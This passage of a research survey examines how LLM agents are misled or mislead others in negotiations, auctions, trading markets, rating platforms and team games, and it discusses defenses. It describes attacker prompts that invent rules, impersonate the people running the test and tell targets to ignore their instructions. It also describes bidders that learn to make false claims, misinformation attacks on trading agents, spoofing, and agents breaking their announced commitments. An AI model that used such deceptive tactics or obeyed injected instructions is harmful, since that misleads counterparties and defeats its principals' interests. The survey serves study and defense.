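| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

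The informed models had used the information to infer the other side's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues compared the reasoning that the models wrote before each offer with the other side's true priorities. Informed agents' accuracy passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and even agents without the summary did better than chance from the conversation alone. But sellers tended to move their offers toward the buyer's inferred preferences without getting anything they valued in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least for its concessions.

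The agents thus used accurate information about the counterparty to decide what to concede. A counterparty can do well against such an agent by making its real priorities clear, so it has little need to feign anything. Feigned concessions are useful against a better negotiator, one that insists on getting something back for whatever it gives. Cosentino and colleagues tried to teach agents to do this by requiring both sides to name a concession, a demand and a concrete exchange before each offer. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals became no more efficient.

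In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price that either side proposed was a far stronger predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. A deceiver can easily exploit this, because an extreme first offer risks little and the agent can mistake it for information about what the goods are worth. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, instructed sellers to use this anchoring effect deliberately, and found that it influenced language models as it does people. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (ICLR 2026) tested models against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games whose equilibria are known. It reports that the models were also susceptible to anchoring and generally tended to concede too much.

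Other research describes agents that give in easily and ask few questions. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites experiments in which people exploited models simply by persisting, and others in which models gave in on trades where a person would have held out. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and probing made up 30% of human negotiators' strategies but under 5% of models' strategies. A buyer who asks why a delivery date matters is more likely to catch a seller feigning interest in it.

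### When knowing the other side's limit backfires

Information about limits was as unhelpful as information about priorities. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal could always benefit both. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid matched or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint.

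In two of the conditions, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range from which the software had drawn its opponent's limit. Bargaining theory for similar situations predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. With all five models, the informed side took less than half. The table shows its share across 80 negotiations per condition, counting failed negotiations as zero.

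| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Not knowing the other side's limit helped negotiators because it led them to make bolder offers. A buyer who knows only that the seller's minimum for a bag of rice is between $1.20 and $2.10 may well open at $1.30, even if the true minimum is $1.80. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed side's first offer went past the other side's actual limit. The informed side opened more moderately and then conceded more.

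The informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents in conversation, but gained little from it. A GPT-5.2 judge that could see both limits rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A second judge from another developer ranked the experiments almost identically but gave different absolute scores. So the side that misrepresented its limit lost ground to the side that opened with an ambitious offer. The uninformed agents did this out of ignorance, but a deceiver could do it on purpose.

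In both studies, the software gave the agents true information, so they didn't have to infer it. An agent might be more suspicious of a limit it had inferred from the other side's offers. If it weren't, a seller could profit by making smaller and smaller concessions to suggest a false minimum price. Neither study tested this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they couldn't learn from them that soft openings were costing them money.

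### Turning a prediction into an offer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied agents that do have such a memory. In their main game, the same two agents bargain repeatedly as a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63, which leaves 20 points to divide. Putting the record of past negotiations in the prompt was not enough to make the agents reliably earn more. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times in a row, their earnings in the last five rounds were mostly about the same as in the first five.

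Liu and colleagues' remedy is to test offers on an imitation of the opponent. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations and summarizes the opponent's habits. The agent comes up with five different strategies and writes a message and an offer for each. The software then simulates the rest of the negotiation from each offer, with the second model playing the opponent, and the agent sends the offer that earned the most.

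This method gives negotiators what the car negotiators lacked, a way to use what they know about the other side's wants to work out which offer will benefit them. In the buyer's role, it raised scores over ordinary prompting by 3.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 10.0 with Qwen3 and 4.8 with Llama 3.3. It beat the alternatives, sometimes narrowly, in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three models, two games and two roles in each game. When the researchers asked the models to do all the simulating inside their own reasoning, the buyers' gains shrank to 0.0, 2.6 and 0.3 points.

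Better inference clearly helped these agents, but it also gave a deceiver more opportunity to mislead them. Suppose the seller that doesn't care about delivery dates has demanded a higher price for early delivery in every past negotiation. The simulated seller will demand one too, and the agent will plan to pay it. An agent that made poor use of its predictions would have relied less on this misleading one.

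Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much errors in the simulated opponent can distort the agent's estimate of what a plan will earn. Let ε be the gap between the simulated and real opponents' probabilities at a given turn, where 0 means identical behavior and 1 means no overlap. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimate is off by at most the sum of ε over the opponent's remaining turns. With five turns left and an ε of 0.02 in each, the error is at most 0.10. Like the earlier bound for noisy opponent models, this one offers little protection against deception, because an opponent can push ε to 1 in a single turn by doing something it has never done before.

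Two features of the design make it easier to manipulate. When it is unclear what the real opponent would do, the simulated opponent is instructed to predict a response that favors the agent. This encourages the agent to try promising offers, but it also means that an opponent will look more generous than it is if it keeps its behavior hard to predict. The simulation is also meant to reproduce the opponent's average behavior over all past negotiations. Liu and colleagues justify this with the theory behind follow-the-perturbed-leader, one of the mean-based rules that a patient opponent can exploit.

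In the tests, the simulating agent also outperformed opponents that used three other methods for learning from experience. But these opponents were adapting to get better deals, and none was assigned to teach the simulation something false. No one yet knows how much a deceiver could gain at such an agent's expense.

### Opponents trained only on profit

To find out what a determined counterparty would do, *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) left the choice of tactics entirely to an automated search. The attacker was GPT-5.2 with a prompt describing the game and its goal. In each round, a program wrote variations on the best prompts so far, tested each one against the target, and kept the four that earned the most. After five rounds, the best prompt played 20 more games against the same target. The search received only the profit from each game, with no examples of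 attacks or judgments about what counted as deception.

The researchers ran this search against six target models in four games. In their version of ultimatum bargaining, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 points. If they agree, each player's profit is their share minus 30 points, so their combined profit is 40. If they don't agree, both get zero. If the attacker makes more than 40, the target has therefore accepted a loss when it could have got zero by refusing.

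| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit after | Target's profit with defensive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

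Before the search, the attacker earned roughly half of the available profit from every target. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 in all 20 games. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other targets, but when it did agree, it lost almost as much as the weakest target. The attacker's average of just under 40 points against GPT-5.2 understates its gain from each deal, because the average includes games that ended without one. The two sides' average profits add up to 26 points, rather than the 40 they would reach if every game ended in a deal, so only 13 of the 20 games did. In those 13, the attacker made about 60 points per game and GPT-5.2 lost about 20.

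The results were similar in the other games. In a trade where the seller's cost was 40, GPT-OSS-120B sold for less than 20 on average. In a game about funding a shared project, it paid the entire cost of 100 for a project worth 70 to it. GPT-5.2 did better in both games, but the attacker still roughly doubled its own profit against GPT-5.2.

Many of the attacker's tactics were false statements. It invented rules, technical faults and penalties for bargaining too long, or pretended to speak for the people running the test. Wang and colleagues write that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics and not on prompt injection, but several of the messages they print tell the target to ignore its instructions, which is prompt injection as usually defined. The attacker also used its offers tactically, opening with extreme demands, making small concessions to draw out larger ones, and placing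 a series of low bids to find the target's minimum. In a sealed-bid auction, it suggested that both sides bid around 15, but then bid 20 itself. The researchers grouped messages by similarity of wording, not by the profit each type produced, so the large profits can't be attributed to misleading conduct alone.

As a defense, the researchers gave each target the records of its own worst games and asked it to write a short list of rules for avoiding the same mistakes. They added the list to the target's prompt and ran the same attacker again. The rules stopped the targets from losing money in ultimatum bargaining, but all six made only small profits. Even GPT-5.2's 9.3 points were less than half of the 20 it would have received from an equal split.

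It is also easier to defend against an attacker that hasn't changed than against one that adapts, as KataGo's developers found. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which they reran the search against the defended targets. Most of the defenses held, and a minority needed further rounds of training.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained opponents for profit, but by changing the model's weights instead of its prompt. They rewarded Qwen3-8B only for its own gains as a buyer or seller and left the other side untrained. As a buyer, it moved prices in its favor by 45% of the gain available in the condition it had trained on. As a seller, it moved them by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty rating fell by as much as 0.72. In the 47% case, the average price exceeded the goods' value to the buyer. Since the two sides trade at the midpoint of their offers,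 a buyer can pay that much only if it bids above its own limit.

The harm came mainly from the prices. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, its messages stayed as bland as before, but its offers exceeded what the other side could afford to accept. The trained pair also closed fewer deals than untrained models did, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

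Newer models can still agree to a loss, even against an opponent that was not trained against them. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 in which the buyer had access to its own valuation of the item, 41.4, but tried to accept a price of 55. A developer can prevent this with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any deal worse than walking away. In ultimatum bargaining, that check would have capped the attacker's profit at 40 per game, whatever the attacker said. The check does not stop feigned concessions, which leave the agent with a worse deal than it could have had, but one that is still better than no deal.

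### Bidders that teach themselves to make false claims

A deceiver may not need anyone to train it if it can learn from its own results. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had information about its real abilities and costs, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, the bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

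Even before this revision, and without permission to deceive, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After a single revision, GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max's share of contracts won rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of turns with a false claim rose from 52% to 68%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception a stable strategy, but one round of revision is weak evidence for that. Some models still won often when told to revise toward honesty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. Revision may therefore have improved the bids in general, with the extra false claims contributing only part of the gain. This comparison is imperfect, however, because Gemini's supposedly honest bids still contained false claims in about 40% of turns. The strongest evidence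 for the researchers' conclusion is that deceptive strategies carried over better to new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won all of the new contracts after revising toward deception and 67% after revising toward honesty.

Similar claims appear in ordinary bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* found that models invented outside offers to strengthen their position, and that o4-mini did this most often. *Who Should Know What?* includes a conversation in which a false claim about cost made a profitable price look like a loss.

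In the bidding experiment, only the deceiver learned from experience. The client chose a winner based on the bidders' statements and never saw whether the winner could do the work. If the client hired the same bidders repeatedly and could check their claims, a dishonest bidder would also have to mislead through its actions, for example by doing several small jobs properly before bidding for a large one.

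## What happens when many agents read the same false signals?

A deceiver can mislead many agents with a single false signal if the signal is public, whereas a seller who feigns interest in a delivery date misleads one negotiator and has to start again with the next. Every trader on an exchange can see the outstanding orders, every shopper on a platform can see a seller's ratings, and every member of a team can read what a teammate announces. The agents also watch each other, so the first reactions to a false signal become further evidence for the rest.

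### Orders placed to be canceled

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that haven't been matched. A long queue of buyers suggests that the price is about to rise. In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell at a high price first places large buy orders, planning to cancel them before anyone can fill them. Other traders see strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the fake orders. In a British case from 2013, a trader allegedly did this in both directions within 0.6 seconds, pushing the price down to buy and then up to sell.

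The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010, but a prosecutor has to show that the trader never meant the orders to be filled. Canceling them isn't enough to prove this, because traders routinely cancel orders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which traders canceled 95% of their orders on the NASDAQ exchange, and the median order lasted less than a second.

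Wang and Wellman (2017) introduced the first version of that paper's simulation in an earlier paper with the same main title. The simulation has 28 or 65 traders who buy and sell one security over 10,000 time steps. The security's true value drifts around a long-run average. Each trader returns about every 200 steps, gets a noisy reading of that value, withdraws any unfilled order and places a new one for a single unit.

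Some traders ignore the order book and set their price from their own readings. Others, the learners, also use the orders and trades they have recently seen to estimate how likely each possible price is to be accepted. For a bid at price P, a learner's estimate is

(B + A) / (B + A + R),

where B is the number of accepted bids at P or less, A the number of offers to sell at P or less, and R the number of rejected bids at P or more. An order that has gone unfilled for only a short time counts as a fraction of a rejection.

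Suppose a learner is considering a bid of $99.90. It remembers six orders that suggest such a bid would succeed and two rejected bids at that price or higher, so it estimates the chance of success at 6/8, or 75%. A spoofer then keeps many bids at $99.99, which go unfilled and together count as ten more rejections. The estimate drops to 6/18, or 33%. A bid above $99.99 looks as promising as before, so the learner has a reason to bid more.

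The simulated spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps a bid for 200 units just below the best genuine bid, moving it whenever the best bid changes. The fake order is much larger than the real demand, since the book normally holds about 12 units on each side when there are 28 traders and about 30 when there are 65. A real spoofer would sometimes end up buying, but the simulated one runs no such risk because the other traders deal in single units and always reach the better bid first, and because the model assumes that the spoofer can react instantly.

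### Does learning still pay?

Wang and Wellman let traders choose among seven strategies that ignore the order book and four that learn from it, then searched for equilibria. They tested nine kinds of market, which differed in how sharply the true value moved and how noisy the traders' readings of it were, each with both numbers of traders. Without a spoofer, at least some traders learned from the book in 16 of the 18 combinations. Learning was most common when there were many traders to learn from, the true value was stable, and each trader's own readings were noisy.

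To measure the harm, the researchers first added a spoofer while holding everyone's strategy fixed. Prices rose in every market that had learners. With 28 traders, the learners' combined gains from trade fell by 184 on average, while the combined gains of traders who ignored the book rose by 19. With 65 traders, the learners' gains fell by 238 and the others' rose by 40. Total gains were around 18,000 in the smaller markets and 43,000 in the larger ones, so the learners' losses were about 1% or less of the total.

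When the traders could change strategy in response, some still learned in 14 of the 18 combinations, though usually a smaller share than before. The table shows the traders' combined gains from trade in four of those combinations, with the share of learners in parentheses. A range means the search found more than one equilibrium.

| Market | Nobody may learn | Learning allowed, no spoofer | Learning allowed, spoofer present |
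|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, stable value, good readings | 16,929 | 18,198–18,246 (88–98%) | 18,076 (78%) |
| 65 traders, stable value, good readings | 40,779–42,938 | 43,010–43,157 (71–95%) | 42,868–42,993 (70%) |
| 65 traders, moderate swings, fair readings | 39,622 | 42,745–42,807 (56%) | 42,624 (52%) |
| 65 traders, large swings, fair readings | 40,458 | 42,144–42,383 (32–37%) | 40,091 (0%) |

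In the first three markets, traders were better off learning from a manipulated book than having no book at all, because the false orders distort part of the information and the rest still reflects what dozens of other traders know. The last row is more worrying because the spoofer made learning unattractive enough that every trader gave it up, and total gains fell by about 5%. When traders in markets of this size kept their strategies, spoofing reduced total gains by less than half a percent. The traders in this market therefore lost far more by giving up learning than they would have by being fooled. The search doesn't necessarily find every equilibrium, so a better outcome may exist.

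The spoofer gained little. In a separate test, it bought one unit cheaply, spoofed for 1,000 steps and sold. With 28 traders, it earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for waiting instead. This gain of 4.3 was far smaller than the learners' loss of 184, because the false order moved the price of everyone's trades and the spoofer had only one unit to sell. In later experiments with larger holdings, Wang and colleagues found that spoofing added between 42 and 61 to its profit.

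These losses come from a crude spoofer that follows one fixed rule. Gu and coauthors (2024) let a program learn its own spoofing strategy and tuned another strategy by search. Both were very profitable and did more damage than the original rule. A trading program may also learn to spoof without anyone intending it. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which a program rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing because some other traders were reading the order book.

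### How the error grows

The mix of traders determined how long the false price lasted. When most traders learned from the order book, the gap between the spoofed price and the normal one tended to widen as trading went on. Learners treated each other's higher bids as independent evidence of demand, although those bids came from the same fake orders. When most traders ignored the book, their orders pulled the price back and the gap shrank. This protected the learners and earned the traders who ignored the book a small profit.

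The gap usually stopped growing near the end, even among learners. By then the traders had taken many readings of their own and relied on them more. A purchasing agent can similarly rely on its own evidence if it can check quality or cost directly, but not if it judges a seller only by what other buyers pay.

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using the order book more safely, neither of which requires anyone to identify a spoofer. In the first, the exchange hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side. The spoofer must then place its orders further from the best prices, where they have less influence, and can't see exactly how many genuine orders are ahead of them. Hiding one or two levels left ordinary traders better off in two of the three markets tested. In the third, where the true value swung widely, traders lost more from the missing information than they gained from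 the protection. A spoofer could uncover the hidden levels by placing small test orders, but it needed several attempts per time step to benefit, and some of the test orders resulted in unwanted purchases.

In the second, each learner leaves one price level out of its calculations. Ignoring the level just behind the best bid, where the spoofer puts its orders, did not measurably hurt the learners when no spoofer was present. A spoofer can respond by moving its orders one level deeper, but this cut its gains from spoofing by about three quarters, even against learners who read the whole book. The defense works because real orders add little information at the level where fake orders are most effective. In a negotiation or a trust game, there is no such predictable place to expect deception.

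### Traders that run on language models

Language models now place real trades, and recent attacks on them mostly work through the text they read. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out that thousands of agents may read the same news feed and follow nearly identical policies, so a single false post can change many portfolios at once. Larger models were only partly protected. The paper also cites AutoRed-Trader, an attack that repeatedly refined its misinformation based on the victim's reactions and succeeded 26.67% of the time on Bitcoin data.

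These attacks use false statements rather than false orders, but the attacker still profits through trading. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an attacker can take a position in the market beforehand and profit directly from the victim's mistaken trade, which settles before a person can review it. The attacker doesn't have to persuade every agent. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) studies trading systems in which separate agents handle company accounts, public sentiment, risk and order placement, and share their conclusions in ordinary language. It identifies social media as the largest opening for an attacker. A false post that enters through the sentiment agent would reach the others as another agent's analysis.

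*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses the term adversarial herding for signals designed to make many similar models react in the same way. In the order-book simulations, the traders who ignored the book limited the error, and even the learners differed in how far back they looked. If most of a market's traders ran on one model with similar prompts, there might be nobody to trade against the mistake. This extrapolates from programs much simpler than language models. A language model shown the same order book might discount a bid for 200 units in a market that usually has 12, or might be influenced by it more than those programs were.

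### Ratings that every buyer sees

In the trust game, a trustee had to build credibility with the same investor it later betrayed. On a platform, buyers share their ratings of a seller, so the seller can earn good ratings from one group and use them to exploit another group that has never dealt with it and sees only the total.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose each item's real quality and the quality they advertised. Buyers discovered the real quality only after paying, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that became public after a delay. The platform set the prices.

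| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$4 |

Misdescribing goods is tempting not only because of the profit per item, but also because poor goods are cheaper to make, so a seller can make more of them. A seller had $18 to spend on production in each round, enough for four good items with a profit of $16, or nine bad ones that could bring in $54 if they all sold as good.

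Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about five known weaknesses of rating systems. Every seller planned to exploit the final round, after which its rating would no longer matter. People do this too. Lei and colleagues cite research that found negative feedback rose 44% before eBay sellers left the platform. In 63% of their answers, the simulated sellers intended to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity, and in 43% they intended to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings had appeared. The plan to build a rating on small sales and then exploit it on large ones, which gradually rising stakes make possible, came up in only 23%.

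The sellers behaved better than these answers suggest. On average, 46 of the 357 sales in a run were deceptive, or about 13%. But buyers bought every item on offer, whatever the seller's record, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ratings restrain sellers and none about how easily a false rating would mislead buyers. Bad ratings never lost a seller any sales, but the sellers couldn't be sure of this, since their instructions said that buyers had limited budgets and might not buy everything. Some of their honesty may have been a response to a penalty that didn't exist.

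The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant to an item advertised as high quality by depositing $8. A buyer who received a bad item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false warranted claim with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from it, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever p is above one quarter. The penalty doesn't depend on future business, so the threat still works in the last round.

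Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%. The sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and the buyers' gains from $776 to $1,485. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller interested only in profit would have gone on selling bad goods without a warrant, since warrants were optional and every item sold without one. The presence of the warrants seems to have turned the sellers' attention toward quality, which might not happen with a model that calculated more carefully. The comparison rests on five runs of each market with one fairly old model, and deceptive sales varied a lot between runs.

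Warrants also made little difference in one of three further tests. The researchers opened a message channel between sellers and used it to put them under financial pressure. When the pressure came from a price war, deceptive sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without. Oddly, the sellers under pressure deceived far less than those in the original market, whatever the rules. The researchers introduced the channel and the pressure together, so either could explain the difference.

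### One defector in a team of four

A deceiver in a market profits from other agents' mistakes, but one in a team can do great damage without gaining anything. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. A player who hunted a hare got 3 regardless of what the others did, and a player who hunted the stag while a teammate hunted a hare got nothing. Before each hunt, every player broadcast one word to the group.

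In some games, the software made one randomly chosen player announce "stag" every time and then hunt a hare. (Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for a component that behaves arbitrarily or maliciously.) The others saw the full record of words, actions and payoffs after each round. The main experiment used Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, with 20 games in each condition. The table shows how often the remaining players hunted the stag.

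| Assigned defectors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always defecting | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always defecting | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, defecting half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

When one player always defected, the other players' written reasoning shows that they noticed the betrayal by the second round. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hunting hares and kept doing so, while Qwen and Llama mostly went on hunting the stag and appealing for cooperation. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, while those that persisted earned 0.45.

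The first figure is about as good as a trusting player can do. An agent that hunts the stag once, gets nothing, and then hunts hares for four rounds averages 2.4 points. The persistent models could never catch the stag, because that takes all four players. Their 0.45 points came entirely from hares, so they hunted hares in only 15% of rounds.

The defector earned 3 points a round, far less than the 8.0 that players averaged in groups with no assigned defector. Nobody trying to maximize points would behave this way, so the experiment is a better model of sabotage, or of a faulty agent, than of profitable deception. It also shows that a saboteur needs to do very little, since one false word and one selfish action per round cut the other three players' earnings by about four fifths.

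### When the defector sometimes cooperates

An agent should switch at once if a teammate will never cooperate, but it can't tell that from a single defection. The teammate may have made an error, or may cooperate next time. Hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 10 points times the chance that all three teammates join in, so an agent should keep hunting it when it puts that chance above 30%. If it leaves for good after one bad round, the others can't catch the stag even if they were ready to continue.

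The condition with an intermittent defector shows how this can lower everyone's score, including the defector's. The defector again promised "stag" every time, but it hunted a hare half the time. If the three honest players had kept hunting the stag, they would have averaged 5 points a round and the defector 6.5. Instead, all four hunted the stag together in only 12% of rounds, and the honest players averaged 2.37 points and the defector 2.64.

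El Mir and colleagues describe the difference as an 11% premium for the defector, but the margins of error are 0.73 and 0.80, so the difference may be due to chance. Both scores are below the 3 points that any player could have got by hunting hares from the start. The defector lost more when trust collapsed than it gained by breaking its promises.

No honest player could have fixed this alone. Suppose each of the other two honest players hunts the stag with probability q. The chance that everyone hunts it is then half of q², which exceeds 30% only if q is above about 77%. By the second round, the honest players were hunting the stag only 62% of the time. Each was right to give up given what the others were doing, although they would all have done better if they had all kept hunting it. A rule for when to quit after a betrayal can therefore suit a two-player game but make the members of a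 team quit far too soon.

The split between the two kinds of model is less stable than El Mir and colleagues suggest. In two other four-player line-ups, GPT-4o gave up permanently in every game it played honestly, but it did so in only 5 of 11 games in groups of five and 5 of 16 in groups of six. In some games it hunted hares from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it.

### Distrust without a deceiver

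A cautious player of this sort does as much damage as a deceptive one. Its teammates get nothing for hunting the stag, and if they switch to hares, they give the next player the same reason to stop. Even the groups with no assigned defector lost some cooperation this way. All four players hunted the stag together in 77% of rounds, and the rate at which individuals hunted it gradually fell from 98% to 85%. Uncooperative behavior spreads here because each agent responds sensibly to what it sees, unlike in the self-replicating prompt injection that *SoK* describes, where a compromised agent sends its teammates instructions that they pass on.

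El Mir and colleagues also caused a collapse with a true statement. They restricted which messages each player could see, again with no assigned defector. In one arrangement, called the ring, players saw messages only from their two neighbors. All four hunted together in 5% of rounds when the prompt described the restriction, and in every round when the software applied the same restriction but the prompt left it out.

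The researchers think that players who know about the restriction start to worry about what the unseen player intends. That is plausible, but the prompt that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players. This omission seems to matter too, because it raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when everyone could see every message. Hiding the restriction would also be a risky way to preserve trust, since players who don't know they are missing messages can't allow for what those messages might contain.

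In another arrangement, one central player saw everything and the others saw only that player's messages. Honest players hunted the stag 13% of the time when a constant defector was in the center and 28% when it was at the edge. Groups with this arrangement and no defector hunted the stag 24% of the time. Most of the harm therefore came from telling the players about the arrangement, and a defector added to it mainly when it was in the center, where all the others saw its messages.

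### Who profits from a broken announcement

An agent gains from a false announcement only if it leads others to act in the agent's favor. Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. Comparing the three steps shows whether an agent had planned to break its word or changed its mind after hearing the others.

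None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the restaurant game, where diners split the bill, but only 15% in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in that second game but broke 62% in a game where somebody had to volunteer for a costly task. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. Where broken announcements were most common, over 90% of them were already part of the model's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. It seems to have waited to hear whether someone else would volunteer.

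Five GPT-5.2 agents in the restaurant game gained nothing from breaking their announcements, because nobody believed them. All five announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2 points each. They would have earned 3 each if they had all ordered what they announced.

Announcements mattered more when the agents ran on different models. The table shows average payoffs for a lone Llama agent grouped with four agents of another model.

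| Four companions | Llama announces first: Llama / companions | Llama's payoff when it announces last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 / 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 / 2.62 | −0.10 |

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat them as nonbinding. The payoffs are consistent with this. If its four companions always order the expensive dish, Llama gets 2 points for doing the same and −1.8 for ordering the cheap one, which also gives each companion an extra 1.2. On that assumption, the averages in the table imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. When Llama announced last, after hearing all the others, those shares rose to about 47% and 55%. Hearing more announcements left Llama worse off, presumably because they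 were false and it gave them too much weight.

The losses lasted for all ten rounds, even though Llama saw every order and updated its trust scores each time. The gaps were much smaller in the other games. Bill splitting is unusual because almost all the benefit of one agent's restraint goes to the others. Llama gave up 3.8 points with each cheap order, and its four companions gained 4.8 points in total. In the game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, an agent that trusts its teammates too much wastes its own effort but benefits them little.

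At first, Claude and GPT both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 on the five-point scale. Their payoffs stayed at 2 points throughout, and neither exploited the other. The trust scores had come to measure how well each agent's announcements predicted its orders. An agent choosing partners by those scores would have ranked a reliably selfish companion above a Llama agent that announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

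## How can an agent detect that it is being misled, and what should it do then?

An agent can look for behavior that no honest counterparty would show, or for a change in a familiar pattern. Both methods can fail, because a good deceiver behaves exactly like the type it imitates until it profits, and some deceivers can profit without ever deviating from that behavior.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 point if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 points at A and 1 at B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so the attacker gains 0.75 on average from attacking either. By the usual convention, an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender would prefer, which is A, and the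 defender loses 0.25 on average.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's values has to learn them by trying different guard schedules and watching which target the attacker chooses. If the attacker always acts as though A were worth only 1 point, the defender ends up splitting the guard's time equally. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would make the same choices, so the defender can't discover the deception by watching for longer. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in such games can always do as well as possible by steering the defender to its maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case result and which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker.

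An agent can detect deception only when the deceiver does something that the type it is imitating would not do, such as a trustee keeping all the money in the last three rounds. By then the agent is already losing, so the speed of detection matters.

### Reasoning about an opponent that reasons about you

Even when a deceiver's behavior reveals the deception, the agent may have no hypothesis that explains what it sees. Researchers describe this problem in terms of levels of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses a numbering in which a level −1 player simply reacts to events. A level-0 player assumes that others only react, and tries to learn how. A level-1 player assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict how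 its own moves will change their beliefs.

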